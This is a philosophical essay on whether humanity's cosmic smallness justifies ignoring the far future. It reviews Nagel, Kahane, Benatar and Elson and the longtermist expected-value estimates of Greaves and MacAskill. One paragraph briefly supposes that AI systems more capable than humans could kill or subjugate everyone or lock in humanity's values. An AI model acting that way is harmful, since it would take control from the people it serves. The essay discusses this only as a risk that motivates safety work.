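# Does humanity's cosmic insignificance limit how much the far future matters?

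## The timescales and the question

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral priorities today. Its supporters think it matters a great deal now whether anyone will be alive, and living well, a million years from now. Some critics argue that human beings occupy a tiny part of the universe for a brief part of its history, and conclude that outcomes so remote should have no weight in anyone's decisions. Others grant that distant people would matter if they came to exist, but hold that our concern should follow human relationships and lifespans.

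Nearly everyone in this dispute favours some planning ahead. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast the usual calls for long-term planning on climate change or poverty, which look decades or perhaps a century ahead, with longtermists' interest in effects thousands or millions of years away. The "far future" here means the time beyond the next century or so. Philosophers who need an exact starting point sometimes choose a later one, as Tarsney does in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, where the far future begins 1,000 years from now.

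### How long things last

Cosmologists date the universe from the oldest light in it. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) gives an age of 13.77 or 13.79 billion years, depending on which other data are included, with a margin of less than 20 million years either way. Our species is harder to date. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* dates modern *Homo sapiens* from about 190,000 BCE. PJ Media (2026), a political news site and so a weak source on this subject, puts the first modern humans at around 300,000 years ago. On these dates, our species has existed for roughly 1/70,000 to 1/50,000 of the universe's history.

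A million years is an ordinary lifetime for a mammal species. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* cites an average of about 2.3 million years for North American mammals of the past 66 million years, from an analysis of more than 3,000 fossil species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* lists fossil-based rates that include 0.4 and 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which correspond to average lifetimes of 2.5 million and about 560,000 years. A species facing a constant risk at those rates would have a 17 to 67 percent chance of surviving the next million years. These figures come from animals without medicine, granaries or nuclear weapons, so they may overstate or understate our own risk. Palaeontologists also tell fossil species apart by bodily features, so they may count a lineage that changed shape as one species ending and another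 beginning.

The Earth should stay habitable for far longer than that. The Sun will swell into a red giant in about 5 billion years and probably engulf the planet, but it is already brightening, which will kill off plant life much earlier. Warmth speeds up the reaction by which rainwater and rock remove carbon dioxide from the air. If this effect is strong, plants will eventually starve for lack of carbon dioxide; if it is weak, the gas will stay in the air and heat will kill them later.

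Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argued from recent data that the dependence is weak. They estimated that land plants will last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, compared with the usual estimate of about 1 billion. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, ran a three-dimensional climate model for both cases and found a maximum of a little over 1.8 billion years in each. Their result for the starvation case assumes that some plants can tolerate far less carbon dioxide than the conventional minimum. If the conventional minimum holds, plants would die out in 1.35 billion years.

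People also need oxygen. *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021) estimates that oxygen will stay above 1 percent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, plus or minus 140 million, though people would suffocate well before oxygen fell that low. In the paper's model, plants eventually run short of carbon dioxide. Graham and colleagues dispute that outcome, so the date may be too early. All of these estimates have changed considerably over time, but even the lowest, from 1982, gave plants another 100 million years.

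Stars will shine for longer still. Adams and Laughlin calculated in *A Dying Universe* that the smallest stars burn for about 10 trillion years and that ordinary star formation stops by about 100 trillion. In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) takes the starlit era to last 10 trillion years and points out that we live in roughly its first 0.1 percent. These dates are relevant to humanity only if our descendants can leave the solar system, and nobody knows whether they can.

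The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, of whom nearly 7 percent were then alive. Its demographers started with two people in 190,000 BCE, filled in constant growth rates between rough population figures for later dates, and applied an assumed birth rate to each period: 80 births a year per 1,000 people until the year 1, and 60 from then until 1750. They have no demographic data for more than 99 percent of that time, yet almost half of the births in their total fall before the year 1. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* shows how much the total depends on the method. With older figures and a start in 50,000 BCE, one method gives about 93 billion and a cruder one gives more than 140 billion. The order of magnitude is probably right. If births continued at their 2010 to 2022 pace, another 117 billion people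 would be born in a little over 800 years.

### Some terms

Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself, apart from what it leads to. On most views, relief from pain has intrinsic value, whereas a painkiller is good because of the relief it brings. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The claim that a world of two million happy people is better than a world of one million equally happy people is axiological, and does not by itself imply that anyone is obliged to have children. The difference between what would be best and what a person must do is important in this debate because one can accept a longtermist's ranking of outcomes and still deny the duties the longtermist draws from it.

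Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives. Much of the longtermist case applies this calculation to small probabilities of very large outcomes.

A longtermist might pay for defences against pandemics largely for the sake of people who will live long after the money is spent. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that far-future effects are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Many longtermists concentrate on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered plague that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be horrific but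 would not qualify.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that we should not worry about the year one million may mean any of these:

- Outcomes that far away have less value, or none.
- They have as much value as ever, but we have less reason to care about them.
- We cannot predict them.
- Counting them would not change what we should do.

People often switch between these in the middle of an argument, and an example helps show how they differ. Suppose a city council has to bury a canister of poisonous waste. It can use a cheap shallow site or an expensive deep one, and geologists expect the shallow site to leak in about a million years.

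One councillor votes for the shallow site because she thinks a death a million years from now is less bad than a death today. She may trust the geologists completely and believe that the council owes strangers as much as neighbours. Another councillor thinks the deaths would be equally bad whenever they happened, but he votes for the same site because he believes a council should put the people of its own city and century ahead of strangers, however many strangers there are.

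A woman across the table accepts neither of these reasons. She would spend the money if she thought it would save anyone, but she doubts anyone can predict whether people will live above the site by then, drink the groundwater, or have a cure for the poison. The mayor counts the distant deaths in full and believes the forecast, but he has also noticed that the shallow site floods every thirty years or so, which would bring the poison up within his constituents' lifetimes. He votes for the deep site for their sake alone, so the far future makes no difference to his choice.

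Each of them would respond to different evidence. A convincing forecast of settlement and groundwater would persuade the woman who doubted the prediction, but not the two who voted with her. A flood barrier at the shallow site would give the mayor a reason to think about the year one million for the first time. Proof that humanity is a speck in the cosmos might conceivably be relevant to how bad the distant deaths would be, but it would not help the council predict groundwater.

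Tarsney also distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a lack of power. Under what he calls the epistemic challenge to longtermism, some available actions would greatly improve the far future, but we can't tell them apart from the useless and harmful ones. Under the control challenge, nothing we can do would make a large and lasting difference, even if we had all the information we could want. The control challenge belongs with the mayor's conclusion that the far future changes nothing, since better forecasting would not answer it. To test prediction by itself, Tarsney assumes that we should maximise the expected total of everyone's welfare. This sets aside disputes about whether distant people count, and it is a useful model of how to argue about one of the four claims at a time.

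### Horizons, edges and slopes

Two kinds of horizon run through the whole debate. A valuation horizon is a date after which a person gives outcomes no weight in a decision. A forecast horizon is a date after which she makes no prediction, or trusts none. A little notation shows where each of them enters. Suppose she is choosing between options A and B. Let w(t) be the weight she gives to year t, and let A(t) and B(t) be the value she expects in that year under each option. The case for A over B is then the sum, over all future years, of

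w(t) × [A(t) − B(t)]

A valuation horizon sets w(t) to zero after some date, whereas a forecast horizon leaves w(t) unchanged but gives her no grounds for putting any particular number in the bracket. If she then treats the bracket as zero, the far future drops out of her sum in both cases, so an onlooker could not tell from her choice which horizon she had. A better forecast would bring the distant years back into her sum only if she had given them weight all along.

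How far ahead people can forecast may be more or less than how far ahead they care. Astronomers forecast the Sun's red giant phase with some confidence, but hardly anyone lets it affect a decision. A mother who hopes her baby will have a happy old age cares about years she cannot predict. In a 1903 passage that Tarsney quotes, the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that no one choosing rationally would rely on "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most". Moore was describing a limit on forecasting, and the passage doesn't imply that people who live beyond that limit matter less.

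A horizon can also be either a sharp cutoff or a gradual decline in weight. With a sharp cutoff at 1,000 years, a plague in year 999 counts in full and the same plague in year 1,001 counts for nothing, a difference that is hard to justify. A gradual decline avoids this problem but may still amount to a cutoff. If the weight halves every century, as it would under a constant discount rate of about 0.7 percent a year, then outcomes 1,000 years away get about a thousandth of their full weight. Outcomes a million years away have their weight divided by a number more than 3,000 digits long, which leaves too little for anything that could plausibly happen to humanity to make a difference.

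The weight given to future years could instead level off. Suppose it falls to a tenth over the first thousand years and then stays there. The next million years would together carry as much weight as 100,000 years at full weight, so they could still dominate the decision. Saying only that concern should fade with distance therefore leaves the main question open, because the answer depends on how fast concern fades and whether it ever stops fading.

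### Why advanced AI raises the question

Advanced AI makes these issues practical, because people who worry about it see two very different stakes. Some researchers warn that AI systems more capable than humans could kill or subjugate everyone now alive, which gives even a person with a valuation horizon of thirty years ample reason to care. Many of them add that such systems could shape the very long-term future by causing human extinction or by fixing in place the values that govern humanity, an outcome known as lock-in. Two people might agree on the probability of each outcome and still disagree about how much the world should give up to lower the risk slightly, because only one of them counts the lives that might follow the roughly eight billion at stake today.

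## The argument that we are too small to matter, and the replies

One argument for disregarding those later lives is that everything human is too small to matter. Bertrand Russell famously expressed the feeling behind this argument in his 1903 essay "A Free Man's Worship". As Kahane (2013) recounts in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Russell wrote of "the slow, sure doom" that falls on the whole human race, and thought that without God we must build our lives on "a foundation of unyielding despair". His friend, the novelist Joseph Conrad, came closer to a practical conclusion when he wrote in an 1898 letter that the fate of a humanity bound to die out "is not worth troubling about".

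The proportions are easier to picture on a calendar. Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, compresses the universe's history into a single year, so that each second stands for 438 years. He puts the arrival of *Homo sapiens* at 22:24 on 31 December, which must be a slip, since that would be 2.5 million years ago. On the usual dates, our species appears between seven and twelve minutes before midnight. Another million years of human history would last 38 minutes, and the next century less than a quarter of a second.

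### What the pessimists claim

The philosopher Susan Wolf accepts that we are insignificant. In passages that Kahane quotes in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, she writes that we want to be important but cannot be, and that pessimists are right about "the futility of trying to make ourselves important". We are too small to make "a big and lasting splash" in the universe, and if there is no God to notice us, it seems we can be significant only to one another.

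Wolf defines a meaningful life as one "actively and at least somewhat successfully engaged" in projects of positive value, according to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019). She traces our wish for such a life to the awareness that all of us are equally insignificant, which moves us to promote good things beyond our own lives, according to *Is the Desire for a Meaningful Life a Selfless Desire?* (2019). So she connects our smallness to a wider concern, unlike people who use it to dismiss the far future.

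David Benatar focuses more on what we can affect. In *The Human Predicament* (2018), which Kahane discusses at length, he argues that nothing we do on Earth has any effect beyond it, and that earthly life is therefore "without significance, import, or purpose beyond our planet". He thinks this applies to each of us and, over planetary or cosmic time, to our species and all life. He still accepts that our lives have significance on smaller scales, and that it matters on Earth whether a person adds to the harm there.

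Hughes also thinks that what we lack is causal power, and he supports this with an example that doesn't involve value. Meteorologists tracking a tropical storm find a large body of warm, moist air in its path. The air turns the storm into a hurricane, which hits empty land and harms nobody. The meteorologists would naturally call the air significant, although nothing good or bad came of it. Hughes believes that we feel the lack of this kind of significance when we think about our place in the universe. If we could steer distant stars, he says, we would feel rather pleased with ourselves. His explanation would also explain why people who believed in a small, Earth-centred universe left little sign of feeling insignificant. This is reasonable evidence about the feeling of insignificance, but it consists mostly of his own reactions and a guess about everyone else's.

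To get from any of this to a conclusion about the far future takes a few more steps:

1. Humanity is minute and brief compared with the universe, and has no effect on almost all of it.
2. Anything so minute, brief and powerless is cosmically insignificant.
3. So nothing that happens to human beings in the far future is cosmically significant.
4. If an outcome is not cosmically significant, it need not concern us.
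5. So far-future human outcomes need not concern us.

Conrad comes close to making the whole argument in his letter. Wolf, Benatar and Hughes accept something like step 3, but all three still care about things they would ignore if they followed step 4. Hughes calls it narcissism to despair over our lack of cosmic power, and he lists "the future and fate of ours and other species" among the things that matter to us most.

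Asked about the end of the universe in The Irish Times' *Does the scale of the universe make human life pointless?*, he replies that it should not matter to us because we and the things we care about "will be long gone by then". This apparent cutoff rests on nothing we care about being left, rather than on our smallness, so it gives no grounds for ignoring a year in which people are still alive.

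### Nagel on the next million years

People often say that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel (1971) replies in *The Absurd* that if so, by the same reasoning, "nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now". That includes the fact that our present actions won't matter then, so this fact is no reason for gloom.

Nagel adds that even if what we do now did matter in a million years, that would not make our lives less absurd. If its mattering now can't save them from absurdity, it is hard to see how its mattering later could. A life that is absurd at seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever, and we would be no less absurd if we were big enough to fill the universe. He also argues that some actions need no later purpose to justify them, such as taking aspirin for a headache or stopping a child from putting his hand on a hot stove.

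Nagel's reply works well against despair, but its effect on a cutoff is harder to judge. On its own, his conclusion that nothing in the year one million matters now is a cutoff. But he claims only that this follows if nothing we do now will matter then. Longtermists reject that condition because they think some of what we do now will matter in a million years, for instance by affecting whether anyone is alive. The argument therefore gives them no reason to ignore that year.

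The claim that nothing we do now will matter in a million years could mean two different things. It might mean that nothing we do now will have effects then. That is a prediction, and it can't be reversed in the way Nagel suggests, because causes only run forwards. Events a million years from now have no effect on us, but nobody thought we should care about them because they affect us.

Or she might mean that our joys and pains will not count for anything when judged from that date. If mattering fades over time like this, it presumably fades in both directions, and a cutoff does follow. But she is not entitled to assume that mattering fades. Nagel points out that she can't know that it will not matter in a million years whether someone today is happy or miserable "without knowing that it does not matter, period". Likewise, she can't know that somebody's misery in the year one million does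 not matter now unless she already knows that it doesn't matter at all, which is what a supporter of the cutoff has to prove.

Nagel thinks our smallness seems relevant because talk of our tiny size and eventual extinction is a metaphor for stepping back and seeing everything we take seriously as arbitrary or open to doubt. Life is absurd, in his view, because we do this while still taking our lives seriously. A person who takes this "nebula's-eye view" finds no standards at all, rather than better ones by which her life is trivial, and then returns to her life with a certain irony. Her doubt applies to her weekend plans as much as to the year one million, so it gives her no reason to stop caring about one and not the other.

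### Is there a cosmic point of view?

Bernard Williams would reject the premise that we can be insignificant from a cosmic point of view. In *The Human Prejudice* he says that the idea of our absolute importance "seems firmly dead or at least well on the way out", but he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that we have failed some cosmic test, because there is no such test. In a passage that Kahane quotes, Williams writes that without a cosmic point of view there is "no other point of view except ours" from which to judge whether what we do is significant. If he is right, nobody can establish that we are cosmically insignificant, because the phrase doesn't describe anything. We could judge the far future only from the human point of view, and the year one million might or might not matter from there.

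Kahane thinks that Williams confuses two questions. The first is whether anything has objective value, meaning value that does not depend on anyone's attitudes, and the second is how important something is, taking into account everything in the universe at all times. Answering the first does not settle the second. A philosopher who thinks that mathematics is a human creation can still calculate the age of the universe, and one who thinks that value comes from human attitudes can still ask how much of it there is and where. The size of the universe also has no bearing on whether value is objective. If the scientific picture of the world rules out objective value, it would do so even in a universe the size of a matchbox.

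 People compare the importance of events across a town, a country or the whole world, and nothing obvious prevents them from going further.

### Value and significance

Kahane argues mainly against the claim that being tiny makes us insignificant. He begins with intrinsic value. A pain is bad because of how it feels, so it is equally bad whatever the sufferer's size or place in the universe, and whether or not humanity later dies out. This answers writers such as the Christian apologist William Lane Craig, who holds that without God our eventual extinction makes it ultimately irrelevant whether we ever existed. If people live longer, the result may be better, but later events cannot cancel the value of lives already lived.

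Kahane grants that how valuable something is for its own sake can depend partly on its surroundings. A broken antique statue, for example, is worth more if few others like it survive. In principle, then, the size of the universe could reduce our value, but he sees no reason to think it does, and how bad pain is does not seem to depend on surroundings in this way. If our surroundings did affect our value, they would probably raise it, since a larger and emptier universe would make us rarer. Even Russell later remarked that there was no reason to worship mere size, and that Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus.

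Kahane explains why thinking about the universe makes people feel unimportant by distinguishing significance from value. To be significant, a thing has to have or bring about enough value to deserve attention, and how much attention it deserves depends on what else there is. A stain on your suit is a nuisance, but it would be wrong to fuss about it after witnessing a terrible accident. An incident that fills several pages of the *Didcot Gazette* may get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England. We are used to things seeming less important as we consider them on a larger scale, so we expect human beings to have no importance at all on the scale of the universe.

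That expectation is mistaken if the wider frame contains nothing else of value. A person in agony has to compete for attention among rows of fellow sufferers, but not when alone in a vast empty hall. As far as anyone knows, most of the universe is like the empty hall, and it does not matter in itself if a lifeless gas giant explodes. Iskra Fileva, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, makes a related point in *Is it hubris to think we matter?* (2023). She argues that saying something matters less than we thought usually implies that other things matter more. Anyone who thinks human beings matter little in the universe ought to be able to name something out there that matters more.

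### If we are alone

In his later paper, Kahane turns this into a formal argument. It rests on what he calls the Value Impact view, according to which importance is always relative to some domain, such as a family, a country or the universe. Ben Jonson was an important Elizabethan writer, but he would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson's own work and influence had been the same. The Solitary Significance Argument then runs as follows, in slightly simplified form:

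1. How important something is in a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the overall intrinsic value there, compared with other things in the domain.
2. So how important something is on the cosmic scale depends on how much difference it makes to the overall value of the universe, compared with other things.
3. If only one thing in the universe has intrinsic value, then the universe's overall value is the value of that thing, which therefore makes the greatest possible difference.
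4. Life on Earth has intrinsic value.
5. So if nothing outside the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth is cosmically important.

The argument depends mainly on the first premise, and the second applies it to the universe. Kahane thinks the third holds whether we measure the difference a thing makes by its share of the total value or by how the total would change if the thing had never existed. He doesn't discuss one exception. If all the good and bad in the history of life on Earth exactly cancelled out, the universe would have the same overall value with or without that life. The argument therefore holds only if the value of life on Earth is positive or negative overall.

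Almost everyone can accept the fourth premise, including pessimists who think life contains more bad than good. By "life on Earth" Kahane means all sentient life on Earth, including other animals. To conclude that humans in particular are cosmically important, he adds the premise that we have far more value than other animals, or at least can bring about more.

The condition that nothing else has value may not hold if scenery has value even when nobody sees it. The universe probably contains trillions of canyons, and their combined value could then far exceed ours. Kahane replies that it would be absurd to look at the night sky and feel insignificant because of all the canyons. He thinks we should either deny that unseen scenery has value or hold that no amount of it could outweigh the value of sentient life. The second option is a strong claim, but few people would trade an inhabited universe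 for a lifeless one with better canyons.

The conclusion depends on whether we are alone, which nobody knows. Kahane accepts that humanity is cosmically insignificant if intelligent life is common, though its importance would be tiny rather than zero. Knutzen argues in *Every History* that our lives are globally insignificant in an infinite universe where every physically possible history takes place. But Kahane thinks that if we are alone, our efforts to avert disaster have "a cosmic urgency" on top of our ordinary reasons for making them, which is close to the opposite of what Conrad concluded.

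Benatar objects that we could have the most value in the universe without having much. Bowhead whales can live for two centuries or more, but that lifespan is not immense by cosmic standards, even if no creature anywhere lives longer. Kahane agrees that our value may be modest in absolute terms, but he replies that importance is comparative, and that if all the value in the universe is on Earth, we have a great deal by that universe's standard.

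This reply saves the argument but makes its conclusion less useful for decisions. If a single slug were the only living thing in the universe, it would be as cosmically significant as anything can be, but it would still have only the value of a slug. So we can know that something is cosmically significant without knowing how much anyone should give up for it. Knowing that something is cosmically insignificant doesn't settle this either. Suppose a doctor can spare a hundred people an agonising illness. This would be a smaller share of everything that matters in a crowded universe than in an otherwise empty one, but the illness would cause the patients just as much suffering, and on the simplest way of adding up value the doctor would do just as much good.

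### Does importance need causal power?

Benatar and Hughes object, more basically, that being alone would not give us more power over the universe. Hughes reports that he feels just as insignificant when he imagines a barren universe as when he imagines one full of life, and if anything more so. He also notes that the famous expressions of cosmic insignificance are about our size and brevity and never mention other civilisations, which would be surprising if people were worried about having rivals.

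Kahane asks us to imagine a device that can change the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies. The planets are lifeless and always will be, so their orbits make no difference to anyone. The device would give us enormous causal reach, but using it would be as pointless as rolling a rock up a hill for ever. When Hughes imagines bending the universe "to fit our purposes", he has in mind power that could bring about things of value, and Kahane suspects that this is why the fantasy is attractive. Hughes more or less agrees that power is worth having only for what it can achieve. His account may still be right about why people feel small, but if so, the feeling is a poor guide to what deserves concern.

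On a more plausible view, which Kahane finds in Benatar and in Robert Nozick, something is important on a given scale only if it both makes a large difference to value on that scale and does so through effects that reach across it. Kahane doubts that the reach of the effects adds anything. For example, the mayor of New York City is more important than the governor of Alaska, even though the governor has far more territory.

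Kahane then examines Benatar's step from the claim that we have no effect beyond the Earth to the claim that we make no significant difference to the "broader universe". That phrase could mean the rest of the universe or the universe as a whole. Nothing we do here makes much difference to the rest, but the Earth is part of the whole, and a part can change the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. A short period of terrible suffering at the end of a pleasant life makes the life as a whole much worse, although it has no effect on the earlier years. If Max Brod had destroyed Kafka's manuscripts, as Kafka wished, they would have influenced nobody, but Kahane thinks Kafka would still have written major works of literature. Some readers will doubt that an unread masterpiece is important, but the painful ending is a more convincing example, and it is enough to show that a difference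 to value doesn't have to be a causal one.

Kahane also mentions in passing that human beings may one day explore the galaxy. This is a stronger objection to a cutoff. If they do explore it, they could meet Benatar's own test by having effects far beyond the Earth, and our present actions could help decide whether they get the chance. Benatar must therefore either say that even a spacefaring humanity would be insignificant or admit that some of what we do now may have cosmic significance. A person who accepts the causal test has a special reason to take an interest in the far future, because that is when human beings would be most likely to pass it.

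### Being one of many

Kahane concedes that the pessimists are right about individuals. Each of us shares the Earth with billions of others whose lives have the same kind of value, so almost none of us is important even within a single country. This would be true even in a universe no bigger than the solar system. He also expects future people to greatly outnumber everyone who has lived so far, unless we go extinct soon.

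If being one of many makes each person less significant, then a vast future population should make people alive today less significant too. Based on the Population Reference Bureau's figures, if births continued at their recent pace for another million years, today's population would go from being about one in fifteen of everyone ever born to about one in 18,000. Measured by the share of value contained in our own lives, we would be much less significant than we seem now.

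Being cosmically insignificant would not make our lives less valuable, since a toothache hurts just as much however many people have one later. It need not make them less meaningful either. Glasgow (2022), in *The Ordinary Meaningful Life*, challenges the common belief that being important is what makes a life exceptionally meaningful.

A large future could also make people today more important. On the Value Impact view, a thing's importance includes the value of its effects. Kahane's example is the death of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which was important almost entirely because of the upheaval it caused. If people alive today caused human extinction, the difference they made would include all the good and bad in the lives that never took place. The present generation's share is small, because it is one group among thousands, but it might be responsible for everything that follows if the difference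 it makes is measured by what would have happened without its choices. The same could be said of earlier generations, any of which might have died out early. If each of them gets credit for the whole future, the credit adds up to many times the future's total value. Kahane recognises that credit is hard to divide when many causes combine, and he sets the problem aside.

Someone who dislikes this dilution doesn't need to leave future people out to preserve the importance of present people. Importance is relative to a domain, so the people in her family or city are as important within those domains as they ever were. If she considers only her own century, people now will matter more within that frame, but she will have learned nothing about the value of people outside it.

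### Elson's argument from evidence

All these replies assume that some things really are good or bad. Elson (2025), in *The size of the universe against robust realism*, argues that the size and emptiness of the universe should make us less confident of this. His target is robust moral realism, the view that there are basic facts about value, which do not reduce to facts of any other kind. He claims that the size of the universe weakens the evidence for this theory of what mattering is, not that it proves nothing matters.

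Robust realism gains support by explaining our judgments about value. On this view, people might judge that torture is wrong partly because it *is* wrong. But the theory also adds a special kind of fact to our picture of the world, which counts against it. Elson holds that an explanation deserves more credit when it covers a larger portion of the total evidence. In a vast universe, our judgments about value are a tiny portion of all the facts we have to explain. On this reasoning, realism has less support in a vast universe than it would in a smaller one, while the extra kind of fact counts against it equally in both.

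The main objection is that a bigger universe doesn't give us more evidence. In the comments on *Does the Size of the Universe Matter to Whether Anything Objectively Matters?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, one reader points out that whenever we test a theory, we first pick out the relevant facts and ignore almost all the others. Elson replies that a theory of reality as a whole has to account for all the facts. The reader answers that someone would still have to turn "everything" into a list of pieces of evidence, and that there is no obvious reason why the list should be longer for a bigger universe.

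A little probability theory makes the objection sharper. Let V be the fact that people make the judgments about value that they do, and let S be the facts about stars and empty space. By Bayes' rule, learning both should change the odds between robust realism (R) and its denial (N) by the factor

P(V and S | R) / P(V and S | N)

If, given our judgments, the facts about the stars are just as likely whether realism is true or false, then S cancels out and leaves P(V | R) / P(V | N), which doesn't depend on the number of stars. Elson relies on inference to the best explanation, and he may not accept that it has to agree with this calculation. But he would then need to explain why it should count against a theory of value that it fails to explain galaxies, which no such theory was meant to do. He acknowledges that there may be serious objections and says he is very uncertain in this area.

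Suppose he is right anyway. A person who was 60 percent confident in robust realism might drop to 50 percent. Her confidence that a child's pain is objectively bad should then fall by the same amount whether the pain occurs this afternoon or in a million years, so the balance between the two doesn't change. She might instead come to think that value depends on human attitudes, which may well favour the near future. In that case her reason for a cutoff would be what people care about, and our cosmic insignificance would have mattered only by changing her mind about realism.

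### Why smallness cannot supply a date

The five-step argument is flawed because it applies equally to the near future. If we need not care about anything that is cosmically insignificant, and all human affairs are cosmically insignificant, then we need not care about next week either. A councillor who voted for the cheap waste site because humanity is cosmically insignificant would have no reason to worry about the city's budget, which is even less significant.

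A defender could answer that present affairs escape the argument because they are significant on a smaller scale, as Benatar allows. But the whole of human history, past and future, is also a small scale compared with the universe. The defender needs some other reason to choose the scale of one century over that of the species, such as the ties between people who live at the same time. Relative size can't be the reason, because if being brief makes something insignificant, the next 38 minutes on Hughes's calendar should matter more than the next quarter of a second.

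The sum for comparing options A and B, with its weight w(t) for each future year, shows the problem in general form. Suppose our insignificance means that every human outcome should get only a fraction k of the weight we used to give it. The sum becomes

k × (the sum over all years of w(t) × [A(t) − B(t)])

Suppose our cosmic insignificance means that the value of everything must be multiplied by some factor k. If k is a millionth, the same option is still best, because the sacrifices we would make today shrink by the same proportion as the benefits in the distant future. If k is zero, no option is better than any other, so pulling a drowning child out of a pond is no better than leaving the child there. A valuation horizon, a date after which nothing counts, would require k to be above zero for earlier years and zero for later ones. Cosmic insignificance gives no reason for such a drop,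 because the universe is no larger around the people of the year one million than it is around us.

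## The longtermist case for counting the far future

If our smallness does not make lives in the year one million worth less than our own, it matters how many such lives there could be, and longtermists begin with that number. Their argument needs three premises: benefits and harms have the same value whenever they occur, the expected number of future people is enormous, and people alive today can improve the prospects of those who come later. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state the first premise as the claim that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

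The best-known early version of the argument from numbers is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros), and that 10 billion people could live around each. On these assumptions, 10²³ possible lives are lost every century that nobody settles the supercluster. He also assumed that each star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷, so if people could live as computer simulations, the loss would rise to 10³⁸ lives a century.

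Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes at most about one percent of the available time, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He was working out what follows from total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare.

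### How many lives, and at what price

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. These decisions are how a society or a philanthropist should spend money and which career a person should choose. Greaves and MacAskill judge options by the evidence available at the time of the decision. A later version of the paper appeared in the 2025 volume that Greaves and colleagues edited.

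They borrow six scenarios from Toby Newberry to estimate the number of future people. "Digital life" here means conscious beings that run on computers, which may or may not be possible.

| Scenario | Duration | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, typical mammal species | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital life | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
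| Solar System, digital life | 1 billion years | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Nobody knows how likely these scenarios are, but the expected number of lives depends mostly on the largest one that has any real chance of happening. A 50 percent chance of no future would only halve the expected number. If the future would otherwise hold 10 billion people per century for a million years, a 1 percent chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years would multiply the expected number by about 100.

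Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the Solar System scenario without digital life is enough to give that figure. For readers who distrust such scenarios, they also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as other mammals. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper instead derives 10¹⁴ from a 0.1 percent chance that ten billion people per century will live on Earth for a billion years.

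The longtermist case depends on our actions making a predictable difference to people in the far future. The effects of most actions probably fade until their expected far-future value is close to zero. Greaves and MacAskill argue that some actions may be exceptions because they affect whether the world enters a persistent state, one it would probably stay in for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would not evolve again. If the world could soon settle into either of two persistent states, one much better than the other, changing the odds now would still make a difference in a million years, unless later events erased that difference, a possibility Tarsney models.

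In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill average two published estimates to put the chance that a pandemic will kill everyone in the next 100 years at 1 in 22,000. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by 1%, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Multiplying this reduction by 10¹⁴ future lives gives 45 million expected lives saved, or about 0.02 for every $100. They compare this with bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. They do similar calculations for asteroids and AI.

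| Lives saved per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the main estimate, every option in the table beats bednets by a factor of more than ten million. On the restricted estimate, NASA's survey does twice as well as bednets, but NASA has already spent that money. Of the options still open, only AI safety beats bednets. Pandemic spending falls slightly short and asteroid detection falls far short. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figure. These numbers therefore don't support strong longtermism for a reader who wants both a cautious estimate of future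 lives and well-measured risks.

### What is best and what we ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill argue separately that people have a duty to act on these sums. They say that when a great deal is at stake, and doing the best thing would neither break a serious moral rule nor demand a very large personal sacrifice, we ought to do something close to the best. A donor who moves her gift from bednets to pandemic research meets these conditions, because she gives up nothing extra. They allow that torture may be wrong whatever the stakes, and that a parent may always be free to save her own child.

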